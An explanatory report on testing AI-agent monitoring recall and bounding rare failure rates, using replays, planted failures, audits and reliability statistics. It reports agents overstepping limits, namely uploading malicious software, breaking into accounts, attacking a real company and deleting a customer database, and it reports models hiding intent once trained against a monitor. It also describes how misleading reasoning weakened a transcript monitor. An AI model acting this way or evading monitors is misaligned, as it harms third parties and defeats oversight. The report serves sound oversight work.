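If the monitoring finds no serious failure in the server agent's first month back (60,000 sessions), either the agent had none or the monitoring missed them. To tell which, the company has to measure what its monitoring would have caught.

If the repair did nothing, monitoring with 90% recall would still report no failures in about 7% of months, and monitoring with 20% recall would report none in more than half.

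Developers often lack a reliable figure for recall, the share of failures their monitoring catches. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitoring misses in open-ended real use. The company in the example can test its own monitoring by replaying the known failure, planting other failures, auditing random sessions and comparing the findings of two independent reviewers.

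### Replaying the known failure

The easiest replay test is to feed the log of the original session to the monitors and record what they flag and when. The agent doesn't run again, so the failure is certain to be in the data.

Anthropic tested several monitors on three of the incidents from its cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, an internal research model had broken into outsiders' accounts, and Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The table shows how much of each session the monitors would have flagged.

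| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Claude Code's action classifier | 66% of actions | 7% of actions | 55% of actions |
| Language model reviewing transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | Flagged, but probably only because the model mentioned the harm | About 50% of actions during the attack |

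The hacking classifiers seem to do best, but they flagged all three sessions within the first 7,000 tokens, which were still part of the instructions. The instructions described a hacking exercise, so the classifiers would probably have flagged a well-behaved model too. Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag so much. A replay test has to include harmless sessions, or a monitor that flags everything would pass.

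The replay also showed how much Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation had misled the transcript monitor. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

Anthropic's newer blocking monitors also catch this behaviour, but its engineers built them knowing what to look for. The results for monitors built for other purposes are a better guide to how well monitoring would catch a failure nobody has seen before.

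A more demanding test is to run the old agent again in the same situation, with the new monitors on and a decoy in place of the customer database. This shows how the agent responds when a monitor blocks it, which a recording can't show. In Anthropic's limited re-runs, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after being blocked and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

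A replayed agent may not repeat its failure, as OpenAI warned about its own replays. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it had committed to its plan, the model held back on the next turn about 23% of the time. Chance can also make a model look safer than it is. In the original run, the internal research model ended its attack after realising that its target was real, but it stopped in only about 5.5% of re-runs from that moment.

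Suppose the old server agent tries to delete the decoy in 30 of 100 replays, and the monitors catch 27 of those attempts. Their recall for this failure is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. If the company instead reported that only three of the 100 replays ended in an unnoticed attempt, the monitoring would look 97% effective, even though the agent made no attempt in 70 of the replays.

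### Planting known failures

Seeded tests can cover many kinds of failure and include the people who review flags. For the server agent, a monthly test could work like this:

1. Someone who didn't build the monitors prepares 50 sessions that each contain a failure. The sessions involve decoy databases, so a missed failure harms nobody.
2. Software feeds them to the monitors at random times among the real sessions. The head of risk's staff keep the only list of which sessions are seeds.
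3. Reviewers handle every flag as usual. They know that the company plants failures, but not which sessions contain them.
4. At the end of the month, staff compare the list with the failures that reviewers confirmed. They then remove the seeds from the count of real sessions.

If the monitoring catches 45 of the 50 seeded failures, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. If it catches 18 of only 20, the estimate is still 90%, but the interval widens to about 68% to 99%.

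Small tests also produce wrong verdicts. The company's conditions require the monitoring to catch at least 75% of the seeds. Monitoring with a true recall of 70% would pass a 50-seed test about 22% of the time, and monitoring with a true recall of 80% would fail it about 19% of the time. With 200 seeds, these error rates fall to about 7% and 3%.

The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for seeds that don't represent the agent's real failures. Suppose 25 of the 50 seeds are sudden deletions and the other 25 are slow sequences of harmless-looking steps. If the monitoring catches all the deletions and 20 of the slow sequences, its overall recall is 90%. But if the agent's real failures are all of the slow kind, the relevant figure is 80%. The company should report recall separately for each kind of failure, although each estimate will be less precise because it is based on fewer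 seeds.

### False threats at airports

Airports have used seeded tests on a large scale. At many of them, software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. The officer learns immediately whether a suspected threat was one of these inserted images. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

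Buser and colleagues compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more of the projected threats also tended to catch more of the real items, so the seeded tests were useful. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that an officer who catches 90% of projected threats would catch 90% of real ones. Similarly, the server agent's monitoring might catch 90% of seeds but well under 90% of real failures.

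Seeds can be too easy if reviewers can tell that they are artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 projected images, and 34% of these showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer could score well by recognising faulty projections. A reviewer of the server agent's sessions might similarly notice that every seed comes from the same few users or has unusually tidy wording. To check, staff can put harmless sessions through the same preparation and see whether reviewers can tell them from real ones.

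Seeds also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. Buser and colleagues found that the average score at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or had come to know the images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%. The company should likewise retire seeds that the monitoring always catches, and keep its engineers from tuning the monitors on the seeds still in use.

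The seeds also affect the reviewers' performance. People find rare targets harder to spot, which is one reason airports add false ones. With the one-stage monitor described earlier, about one flag in 220 would mark a real failure. Planting 50 seeds a month would raise the share of flags that mark a real or planted failure to about one in 14, and reviewers would probably pay closer attention. Recall could fall if the seeds stopped after a good test, so the company should keep planting them throughout the trial.

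### Auditing random sessions

Random audits can find failures that nobody thought of, which replays and seeds don't contain. Staff draw sessions at random from those that no monitor flagged, and a reviewer reads each one closely for anything the agent shouldn't have done. Suppose the agent has started copying customer files into an unprotected folder in one session in 300, and no monitor checks for this. An audit of 3,000 sessions would probably include about ten cases.

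Audits are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If reviewers find no failures in the audit's 3,000 unflagged sessions, the company can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than one unflagged session in 1,000 contains a failure. That limit is 20 times the agent's old failure rate, and it would be higher if the reviewers overlooked some failures. At 15 minutes a session, the audit would take 750 hours. Lowering the limit to the old rate of one in 20,000 would require 60,000 sessions with no failures, which would take 15,000 hours to review.

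The audit was also likely to come back clean even if the monitoring was missing failures. If the agent still fails once in 20,000 sessions and the monitoring catches 90% of failures, it misses about one failure per 200,000 sessions. An audit of 3,000 sessions would have only about a 1.5% chance of including a missed failure.

The company can use the time better by auditing riskier sessions more heavily. Its conditions require at least 5% of the trial's sessions, about 3,000 a month, to involve customer databases, where the agent could do the most damage. Reviewers could read a whole month of these sessions in the same 750 hours. They would learn nothing about the other 95%, though, so some of the audit should still be random.

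Reviewers can also search for failures by looking for signs that users were dissatisfied. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then to judge whether the system's behaviour might have caused this. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. For the server agent, reviewers could start with sessions after which a user asked for a file back or redid the work by hand. This kind of search can uncover new failures, but the sample is too selective to show how common they are overall.

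### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who read the same sessions independently can estimate how many failures both of them missed. The method comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Suppose two reviewers separately read 500 sessions in which the agent ran into a permission error, looking for any violation, however minor. The first finds 20 violations and the second finds 15, with 12 in common:

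| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer found** | 12 | 8 |
| **First reviewer missed** | 3 | About 2 (estimated) |

The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 violations, or 60%. If the second reviewer found the same share of all the violations, then the 15 they found are 60% of the total, which must be about 25. Together the reviewers found 23 different violations, so about two remain unseen. The formula is:

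estimated total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) ÷ finds in common

This formula can be biased when the counts are small. A correction by the statistician Chapman reduces the bias by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, which here gives 24.8 instead of 25. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six methods in simulated software inspections and recommended Chapman's for deciding whether to inspect again after two reviewers have finished. The review literature they cite suggests that such decisions matter, because inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

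An estimate based on so few finds is rough. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer to give a range as well as a single figure. In the example, an approximate 95% interval runs from zero to about five unseen violations.

The estimate is also usually too low, because it assumes that every violation is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers' findings are independent. In practice, both reviewers tend to notice the obvious violations and miss the subtle ones. Suppose there are 40 violations, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each of the 20 obvious ones but only a 20% chance of spotting each of the 20 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 22, with 17 in common, so together they find 27. The formula gives a total of about 28, which would lead the reviewers to expect one or two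 unseen violations when there are actually 13.

Studies of software inspections found the same bias. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested the methods on real software documents and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects, most severely with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, and improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. The company could make a similar correction by including seeds among the 500 sessions and counting how many both reviewers missed.

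Shared blind spots are a particular risk when both reviewers are AI models. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same failures. The company would do better to pair a person with a model, or a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning with one that reads only its actions. The Mythos 5 transcript shows how much difference that can make.

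This method doesn't work for the most serious failures, because they are too rare. The formula divides by zero if the reviewers find no failures in common, and they have nothing to compare if they find none.

### Following a flag until the agent stops

A flag prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, or software does so automatically. Seeds let the company test the whole process. Suppose it follows the 50 seeds through every step and gets these results:

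| Step | Seeds completing it | Average time added |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the session | 45 | 4 seconds |
| Alert reaches a reviewer | 43 | 1 minute |
| Reviewer confirms the failure | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Agent stops | 34 | 3 minutes |

The monitor's recall is 90%, but the monitoring as a whole caught 36 of the 50 failures, or 72%, which is below the company's 75% requirement. The agent stopped in only 68% of cases. The largest loss came from reviewers dismissing seven correct flags, so the company would gain more from improving the review than from buying a better classifier.

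Anthropic's reviewers made the same mistake when they dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments. Anthropic didn't publish how many flags they wrongly dismissed or why, though its backlog of unvetted environments may have encouraged them to clear flags quickly. Besides tightening its criteria for dismissals, Anthropic expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to reduce the monitors' false alarms.

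The company can find wrong dismissals by having another reviewer judge the same flags without knowing the earlier decision. With the two-stage monitor described earlier, reviewers dismiss about 30 flags a month, and a colleague could recheck all of them in a day. With the one-stage monitor, they dismiss about 600, which would take 150 hours to recheck. Checking a random 100 would be quicker, but even if all 100 dismissals were correct, up to 3% of the rest could still be wrong.

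The company should set a separate target for how quickly the agent is stopped. In the table, stopping it takes about 26 minutes on average, long enough for it to start about 36 more sessions. The average can also hide dangerous delays. If reviewers respond within ten minutes during the day but take two hours at night, the company should plant some of its seeds at night and report the slowest responses as well as the average.

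Staff also have to test what happens when nobody responds to an alert. If the company adopts a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unresolved flags, it could plant a failure, tell reviewers to ignore the alert, and check whether the agent stops on time. OpenAI's automatic stop failed during the September breach.

The test results have to reach the person who makes the decision. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that airports had not sent all their results from projected threats to the national database, although the rules required it. The causes were incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. If the server agent's seeded tests ran every month but the failed ones were never reported to the head of risk, the company could end the agent's trial when its own conditions required the trial to continue.

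### When training uses the monitor

A monitor provides weaker evidence of good behaviour if engineers also use it to train the agent. Suppose they retrain the server agent and penalise it whenever the monitor flags a session. The agent can avoid penalties either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers penalised models for written reasoning that revealed intent to misbehave. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI recommended against strongly training advanced models' reasoning in this way, so that it would remain useful for monitoring.

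An invented example shows how misleading the results can be. Before retraining, the agent misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 test sessions, and the monitor flags 90 of them. Afterwards, it misbehaves in 40 of 1,000, and the monitor flags four. Misbehaviour has fallen by 60%, but flags have fallen by 96% and the monitor's recall has dropped from 90% to 10%. Engineers who measured recall with seeds made from the old agent's failures could still get 90%, because those seeds contain the kind of misbehaviour the monitor already recognised.

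The company therefore needs new seeds based on how the retrained agent fails, and at least one monitor that the engineers never used in training. If that monitor's flags fall much less than the training monitor's, the agent may have learned to evade the training monitor. Engineers create a weaker version of this problem when they try several repairs and keep the one that triggers the fewest flags.

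### Review by outsiders

The people who built the monitoring may overlook its weaknesses or have reasons to play them down, so an outside review is useful. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and found weaknesses, but The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that they had not verified the patches OpenAI said it had made to its production safeguards.

The terms of the review affect how much outsiders can learn from it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The reviewers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was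 already expanding it during the review.

For the server agent, the company could give an outside auditor a narrower task that is easier to repeat. The auditor would write the seeds, keep the list and publish the share the monitoring caught. When the company says it has fixed a weakness, the auditor would run the test again with new seeds before the head of risk counts any more sessions towards the trial.

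## How many clean observations are needed

Once the server agent has run for a while without a detected failure, the company wants to know how high its failure rate could still be. This is simple to calculate if the agent and its mix of work stay the same and the result of one session does not affect the next. Real systems often violate at least one of these assumptions, which changes the number of clean sessions needed.

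### The rule of three

If the agent's failure rate is p, it gets through one session without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n sessions with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean record is evidence against a particular rate if an agent with that rate would rarely have produced such a record. Statisticians usually take "rarely" to mean 5% of the time, so the upper bound is the rate that solves:

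(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 60,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 3 ÷ 60,000, or one in 20,000. Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975.

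The 95% confidence means that if the agent's failure rate were above one in 20,000 sessions, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 60,000 without a failure. The probability that the agent's rate is below one in 20,000 may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the company had reason to believe beforehand.

A company can choose another confidence level. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that the choice of confidence level may matter when researchers interpret early data. The table gives the number of clean sessions needed to rule out various failure rates, assuming that the monitoring catches every failure.

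| Failure rate to rule out | Sessions at 95% | Days at 2,000 a day | Sessions at 99% | Days at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 4,600 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 30 | 92,000 | 46 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 75 | 230,000 | 115 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 460,000 | 230 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 300 | 920,000 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,500 | 4,600,000 | 2,300 |

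Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the observation time by about half, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as long. It takes a month to show that the agent's failure rate is no higher than one in 20,000, and most of a year to show that it is no higher than one in 200,000.

The rule applies only to records without failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) handles other records with the exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which finds the failure rate at which so few failures would be unlikely. With one failure in n sessions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n. To allow one failure, the company would therefore have to design its trial with about 316,000 sessions instead of 200,000. An agent that fails once in 200,000 sessions would then have about a 67% chance of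 passing, up from 47%. The longer trial would take 158 days, so the company would also have to extend its 150-day limit.

### A low rate does not prove a successful repair

Sixty thousand clean sessions rule out a failure rate above one in 20,000, but they don't show that the repair made a difference. The old rate was estimated from a single failure and may have been much lower. If the old agent failed once in 100,000 sessions, it would have had a 55% chance of completing 60,000 clean sessions without any repair.

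The company can directly compare the periods before and after the repair. If the repair changed nothing, the single failure was equally likely to occur in any of the 80,000 sessions, so it had a 25% chance of falling in the first 20,000. That chance is too high for the company to rule out that the repair made no difference. It drops to 5% only after 380,000 clean sessions, when the first 20,000 make up one-twentieth of the total. The agent would need 190 days to complete that many clean sessions.

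This matters less than it may seem, because the company's conditions require a low failure rate, not proof of improvement. But a manager who reports after 30 days that the repair has worked is claiming more than the count supports.

### Allowing for missed failures

When a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients and the length of the study, but not for how thoroughly the researchers looked.

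To include the first, let s be the share of sessions that the monitoring covers and d its recall. The chance that a session contains a failure and the monitoring finds it is then p × s × d. Putting this in place of p gives:

p ≤ 3 ÷ (n × s × d)

If the monitoring covers all 60,000 sessions and catches 90% of failures, the bound rises from one in 20,000 to one in 18,000. If it covers a random 5% of the sessions with the same detection rate, the bound is one in 900.

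The rule also applies to subgroups. About 3,000 of the month's sessions involve customer databases, and even with perfect recall, a clean record in those sessions rules out only rates above one in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns that, paradoxically, the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The bound is the highest rate the data can't exclude, so a small group gets a high bound even if the agent never fails in it.

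The correction assumes that the company knows the recall exactly, although catching 45 of 50 seeds gives only an estimate. The company can allow for both uncertainties by dividing the 5% error allowance between them:

1. It allows a 2.5% chance of error in the count of clean sessions. The 3 in the formula becomes 3.69, because ln(0.025) = −3.69.
2. It allows a 2.5% chance of error in the recall, and uses the lower limit of 78.2% instead of the estimate of 90%.
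3. It combines the two: 3.69 ÷ (60,000 × 0.782) is about one in 12,700.

To reach a bound of one in 20,000 by this method, the company needs about 94,000 clean sessions, which would take 47 days instead of 30. Planting more seeds helps little. If the monitoring caught 180 of 200 seeds, the bound after 60,000 sessions would improve only to about one in 13,800.

The company's trial has this weakness, because its 200,000 sessions are enough only if recall is 75%. Monitoring that caught 38 of 50 seeds would pass the test with a measured recall of 76%, but its true recall could be as low as 62%. The trial would then support a rate of about one in 33,500 instead of one in 50,000. Pooling the results of several monthly tests would recover some of the difference.

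*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on safety-critical software, sets a stricter standard. It states that nearly 500,000 failure-free hours are needed to claim 100,000 hours per failure with 99% confidence. It also requires that the software and its use stay unchanged and that failure detection be perfect, since a single missed failure would overturn the conclusion. Measuring recall relaxes the requirement for perfect detection, but only for the kinds of failure that the seeds represent.

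### Even odds for the next month

Managers may care less about the failure rate than about whether the next month will also be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if software has run for some time without a failure, and the observer has no other evidence, it has about an even chance of running that long again without one.

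The version for sessions starts from a flat prior, the assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean sessions is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean sessions is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more sessions will be clean after n clean ones:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

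After a long run of clean sessions, the chance that the next run of the same length will also be clean is almost exactly one half. After 60,000 clean sessions, about a month's worth, the server agent would have about a 97% chance of a clean next day, 50% of a clean next month, and 8% of a clean next year. For a 90% chance of a clean year, the company would first need about nine clean years.

This is consistent with the 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000, because rates well below that bound can still produce failures in a month. An agent that fails on average once in 60,000 sessions has a 63% chance of at least one failure in the next 60,000.

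Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is unrealistic. For the server agent, it would make a failure rate between 50% and 51% as likely as one between 0 and 1%. They therefore also examined an observer with real prior beliefs, who sees 1,000 clean hours and concludes that the software has an even chance of running for a million. In one of their examples, that observer must have given the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, so the 1,000 clean hours raised the estimate by only about four percentage points.

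Self-driving cars present the same problem on a larger scale. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. RAND calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than theirs. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

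Aircraft software is even harder to verify. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take about three billion clean hours to demonstrate. They conclude that better statistics can't make up for the missing evidence. They prefer designs that don't depend on such extreme reliability, and cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

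### How much one failure counts

A clean record and a single failure can differ greatly in strength as evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares them using likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than another. She asks whether a test of 520 prompts can show if a model's rate of harmful outputs is at a certain level or half that level. The table gives the strength of each result in bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of one hypothesis.

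| Higher of the two rates | No harmful output | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits for the lower rate | 0.9 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.4 bits for the lower rate | 0.6 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

A clean test provides almost no evidence when harm is rare, and one harmful output outweighs it many times over. Kaur finds that the clean test is the stronger evidence when harm is common. In that case, however, both results can favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, a model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so finding only one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than finding none.

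For the server agent, the company might compare the old rate of one failure in 20,000 sessions with a repaired rate of one in 200,000. After five days, or 10,000 sessions, a clean record favours the repaired rate by a factor of only 1.6, while one failure in that time would favour the old rate by a factor of 6.4. After 30 days, a clean record favours the repaired rate by a factor of 15.

How much evidence the company should require depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose managers initially consider the two rates equally likely, and restoring a faulty agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying a good one. By Kaur's rule, the clean record should then favour the repaired rate by a factor of at least 100, which takes about 102,000 sessions, or 51 days.

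Kaur also distinguishes how often a system causes harm from whether it can. One reproduced failure is strong evidence that the agent can delete a customer database, but no number of clean sessions can show that it can't, because an agent that deletes databases only rarely would produce nearly the same record.

### What earlier evidence can save

The rule of three leaves out everything the company learned before the trial, including what it learned from the investigation, the replay tests and other repairs. Bayesian methods can include this evidence as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. But when a trial finds no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify all the probabilities in it.

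In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference to this question. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example that they are 80% confident the agent fails less than once in 200,000 sessions. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is tolerable. For a clean record, this prior puts 80% of the probability at one failure in 200,000 sessions and the other 20% just above the highest rate the company will tolerate.

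If θ is the confidence before the trial, ε the target rate and p the highest tolerable rate, the clean sessions needed for 95% confidence afterwards are:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

If the highest tolerable rate is one in 20,000 and the target is one in 200,000, an assessor who starts out 80% confident that the rate is acceptable needs about 34,600 clean sessions, or 17 days. The result is also easier to interpret than the classical bound, because it is the probability that the rate is acceptable. If recall is below 100%, the assessor divides the number of sessions by the recall, as before.

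Justifying the 80% is difficult. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, later turned out to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for such a record. If a method has succeeded in all k of its past uses, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is (k + 1) ÷ (k + 2). The table uses that chance as the confidence before the trial.

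| Comparable repairs, all successful | Confidence before the trial | Clean sessions needed | Days at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65,400 | 33 |
| 2 | 75% | 41,000 | 21 |
| 4 | 83% | 29,700 | 15 |
| 8 | 90% | 16,600 | 8 |

Eight good repairs would cut the trial from a month to about a week. But each repair would have to be comparable, and the company would have to know that each repaired agent failed less than once in 200,000 sessions. Establishing that from clean records alone would take 600,000 sessions per agent. Under the formula, an assessor who starts at 95% could also skip the trial, so whoever sets the starting figure largely decides the result. The head of risk should set that figure before the trial, like the other conditions.

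The savings can also disappear after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how much it matters if failure records for a self-driving car's safety monitor don't distinguish unnecessary interventions from missed dangers. It makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails.

After a monitor fails once, taking the type of failure into account can greatly change how many clean decisions are needed. In one scenario, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who considers the type of failure needs about ten trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who ignores it. In another scenario, no number of clean decisions is enough. The assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way, so a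 single such failure suggests that the monitor isn't good.

These are worst-case results for extremely low failure rates, and the study assumes that the records contain every failure. The results still give the server company a reason to log whether the agent deleted, overwrote or locked data, because a bare count of failures could make the agent's recovery look far easier than the evidence allows.

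### Counting precursors and adding a second safeguard

Near misses give early warning of a change, and they can also help test a repair. Suppose the old agent made 20 forbidden but harmless login attempts in its 20,000 sessions, plus one that led to the deletion. If nothing has changed, the returned agent should make about ten attempts in its first five days. Two or fewer would be good evidence of a change, because an unchanged agent would make so few only about 0.3% of the time.

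Turning these attempts into a failure rate is much harder. If the returned agent makes six attempts in 60,000 sessions, and about one attempt in 21 leads to a deletion, its failure rate is about one in 210,000 sessions. But the one-in-21 figure is based on a single deletion. Allowing for uncertainty in both the attempt rate and that figure gives an upper bound of about one in 19,000, slightly higher than the bound the rule of three gives for a clean month. The repair may also have changed how often an attempt leads to a deletion.

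Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Predicting how often disengagements will happen helps developers plan, but the researchers argue that extrapolating the trend can't support a safety claim.

A second safeguard can do more. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach* describes a complex system paired with a simple one whose only job is to make things safe if the first fails. The complex system is too complicated for anyone to prove perfect, but engineers may be able to check the simple one thoroughly. The chance of a dangerous failure is then at most:

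C + (1 − C) × A × B

Here, A is the chance that the complex system fails, B is the chance that the simple one has any flaw, and C is the chance that a single cause makes both fail.

Suppose the server agent attempts an unauthorised deletion once in 20,000 sessions, and there is a 1% chance that the rule meant to block such deletions has a flaw. Suppose also that once in a million sessions a single fault, such as an inventory that lists a customer database as a test copy, both leads the agent to attempt a deletion and stops the rule from blocking it. The company could expect at most about one completed deletion in 670,000 sessions. Ruling out a higher rate from a clean record alone would take about two million sessions.

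The figures for B and C rest largely on judgement, and C contributes two-thirds of the total, so the company has to check carefully for shared causes. The calculation would not shorten the trial, because blocked attempts count as failures under its conditions. It does support the claim that few attempts will do any damage.

### Making rare failures easier to find

Engineers can test the agent in situations where it is likely to fail, rather than wait for a failure. Suppose the old agent tries to delete a decoy database in 30% of replays, while a repaired one would do so in 1%. Twenty clean replays in a row would then be about 1,000 times more likely with the repaired agent than with the old one. In ordinary use, it would take more than 150,000 clean sessions to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is a tenth of the old one rather than unchanged.

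Kaur cautions that such a test is valuable only if harmless and dangerous systems respond differently to it. Each replay must also start afresh, because 100 attempts that are each adapted to the last count as only one trial. Even then, clean replays are evidence only about the failure they test for.

Ordinary tests of language models often ask each question once, although a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts.

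Angell and colleagues found a quicker way to estimate such small probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect the harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered version. If the original would give a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version once in ten, each time the altered version gives that answer counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. The average of these weights estimates the original model's rate.

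The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But each estimate applies to one exact request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. They could use results from many requests to predict the average and worst risk on new requests, as long as the evaluation set was informative about the new ones.

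This method would be difficult to apply to the server agent. The company would need access to the model's internal activity and output probabilities, which the provider may not allow. A session also involves many actions and responses from other software, so engineers would have to simulate the servers realistically. The method is most useful for a narrower question, such as how often the repaired model would issue a deletion command at one point in the original incident.

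Nazeri and colleagues object that estimates like these come without guarantees. They search for harmful outputs to a given request and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. Since the search may miss others, the total is a proven minimum for the chance of harm on that request, provided the classifier has judged the outputs correctly. If the company found a minimum above 1 in 50,000 for a routine request, after adjusting for how often users make it, it could reject the repair before the agent handled any live sessions. A minimum of zero would not show that the repair was safe, so the company would still need other evidence.

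## How a fix, an update or a change of use alters the count

The rule of three applies only while the agent and its mix of work stay the same. A company that returns an agent to service has usually changed it already, will probably update it again, and may give it easier work at first. After each change, the company has to decide which earlier sessions still count.

### Passing the same test again

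Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how to retest software after a failure has been fixed. They took up the problem after one of them had discussed the testing of software that has to shut a nuclear reactor down safely on demand. The target was fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence, and they calculated that 4,602 simulated demands without a failure would show this. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to remove the fault, and the regulator would have to decide what test the repaired software should pass.

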